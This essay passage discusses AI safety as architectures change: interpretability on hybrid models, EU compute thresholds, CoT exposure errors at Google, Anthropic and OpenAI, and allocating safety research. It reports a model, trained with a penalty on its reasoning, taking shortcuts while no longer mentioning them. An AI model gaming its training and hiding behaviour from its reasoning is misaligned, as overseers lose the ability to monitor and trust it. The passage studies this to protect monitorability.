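A rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, is doing better. It predicts that language models will keep using written reasoning through 2027. It also predicts that people will agree by then that language models are levelling off, which looks much less likely after the past year's results.

### Interpretability tools on recurrent and hybrid models

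Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, and many of their tools come from work on transformers. With full attention, for example, they can look up how much weight a token gave to each earlier token. Linear attention stores no such record because it blends the tokens into one memory. The blending is simple arithmetic, so researchers can reconstruct each token's contribution by running the text again, but the delta rule's corrections make the result harder to interpret. In Kimi K3, only 24 of 93 layers provide this record.

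Other tools depend less on attention. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. One tool steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal numbers. Another reads the model's prediction of the next token partway through its layers. The third looks for the right answer inside a model trained to give wrong ones. Most of the tools worked, and using the models' running memory improved some of them.

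Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found larger differences in a more recent study, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Massive activations are a few internal numbers in transformers, attached to particular tokens, that are at least thousands of times larger than typical ones. In an ordinary transformer they stay large through most of the middle layers, but in hybrids they rise just before each full-attention layer and then shrink, unless another full-attention layer follows soon.

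The table shows how much of their size they keep, on average, between two of these peaks, relative to the lower one. The models have 1.3 billion weights, and each column is for a different kind of linear layer.

| Layers with full attention | RetNet | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| 1 in 6 | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 1 in 3 | 85% | 84% | 78% |

About a quarter of Kimi K3's layers use full attention, so by this measure it is probably closer to an ordinary transformer than to the sparsest hybrids. Su and colleagues found the same pattern of peaks in 12 published models with up to 397 billion weights, including versions of Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5.

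Researchers usually trace massive activations by picking the token with the largest activations in each layer, which in a transformer is normally the same token throughout. This does not work well on its own in hybrids, where the largest activations move from one token to another, so the method can treat several tokens as one. Su and colleagues instead found the token that receives the most attention in the full-attention layers and followed it through the whole network. Their method needs some full-attention layers, so it would not work on a purely recurrent model.

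The models need these numbers to work well. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest at the input to each full-attention layer, average accuracy fell by 22 to 64 percent of its normal level. But tracing them is basic research, a long way from detecting dangerous intentions. The two studies suggest that a new architecture would force researchers to check and repair their tools, but not to start again. Neither study tested a model that reasons in internal states. Developers would need interpretability most for such a model, since there would be less text to read.

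### Compute thresholds and tests before release

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The rule is practical because developers can estimate the amount of computation before training ends, long before anyone can test what the model can do. It assumes that the most capable models need the most computation.

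Hybrids have hardly changed this. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of text for a large model. Linear attention saves the most computation on very long texts, which are only part of training.

Ordinary progress has done more to weaken the threshold. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, well below the threshold. Reasoning weakens it further, because a model can improve by doing more computation after training. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third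 of the threshold. R1 was still one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025.

The kind of AI that Byrnes expects would make the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations useless. A gaming chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach it. He expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be able to train such a system, so he thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. The EU has some protection against smaller errors because the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but the Commission has to know that the model exists.

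Testing before release depends on people using the same model the developer tested. Today's language models keep their weights fixed after release, and so do hybrids. The systems that Sutton and Core Automation want to build would keep learning from experience. A test result would then describe only the model's starting point, and developers would have to repeat their tests for as long as the model was in use.

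### How Google weakened a safety method by accident

Safety methods can also stop working when the architecture stays the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an error in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts, but the penalty was also based on the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The first figure alone would have made the training look successful.

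The model's reasoning had become a worse guide to what it did, although the reasoning was still in ordinary English and the network's layout was the same. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training a model on how its reasoning looks could have this effect. Google cites the result as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes while it reasons.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that set its rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed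 its procedures after that one.

Such exposure does not always do visible damage. At OpenAI, some AI graders had access to models' reasoning during training, but OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by a Redwood researcher, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's result may differ from Google's because Google's penalty directly targeted the behaviour that the reasoning revealed, whereas a grader that merely has access to the reasoning may be little influenced by it. The evidence does not establish how much exposure is safe. Google's result shows that a single mistake can be enough to do damage, and such mistakes are harder for outsiders to notice than a new architecture with a name and a published paper.

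### Preparing only for today's systems, or waiting for the next

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety, alignment and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He says many of them accept in principle that a new approach is possible, but answer every other question as if it were not. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* makes a similar complaint. It focuses mainly on the risk from research on systems that learn continuously, as people do, and argues that this research could reach human-level AI much sooner than language models.

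A simple calculation suggests how much safety research should go to alternatives to the transformer. If each doubling of the number of people who study one kind of AI adds the same amount of value, the best way to divide researchers is in proportion to how likely each kind is. If a real replacement for the transformer has about a 10 percent chance of leading by the end of 2030, it should get about 10 percent of the researchers, at least twice the share that Byrnes's estimate implies. If safety work on the successor were also twice as valuable, because the successor was more dangerous, its share would rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent. These numbers are rough, and most replacements would be less radical than the one Byrnes fears. But the calculation supports more work on alternatives, though not a general move away from language models.

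Waiting for the next architecture is the worse mistake. Someone who decided in 2022 that language models were about to reach their limit, and put off safety research until something better came along, would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and what researchers have learned from them. Christiano's calculation gives another reason not to wait. If there is a 90 percent chance that the leading design will still be related to today's, knowing this for certain would make safety work at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as productive.

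Waiting also assumes there will be time to catch up, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues there may be very little. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies already have the computing power to scale up a new design quickly. Moonshot's quick move from Kimi Linear to Kimi K3 fits this argument, although K3 kept most of the transformer, and a design that departed further from it would probably take longer.

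Researchers can reduce both risks with fairly little work by trying each interpretability tool on a hybrid and a recurrent model as well as on a transformer, and by measuring what models can do without written reasoning. Developers can run both kinds of test before they commit to a new design. Korbak and colleagues recommend that a company consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people cannot monitor. If the company releases such a model, they want it to explain the decision in the safety documents it publishes with the model.
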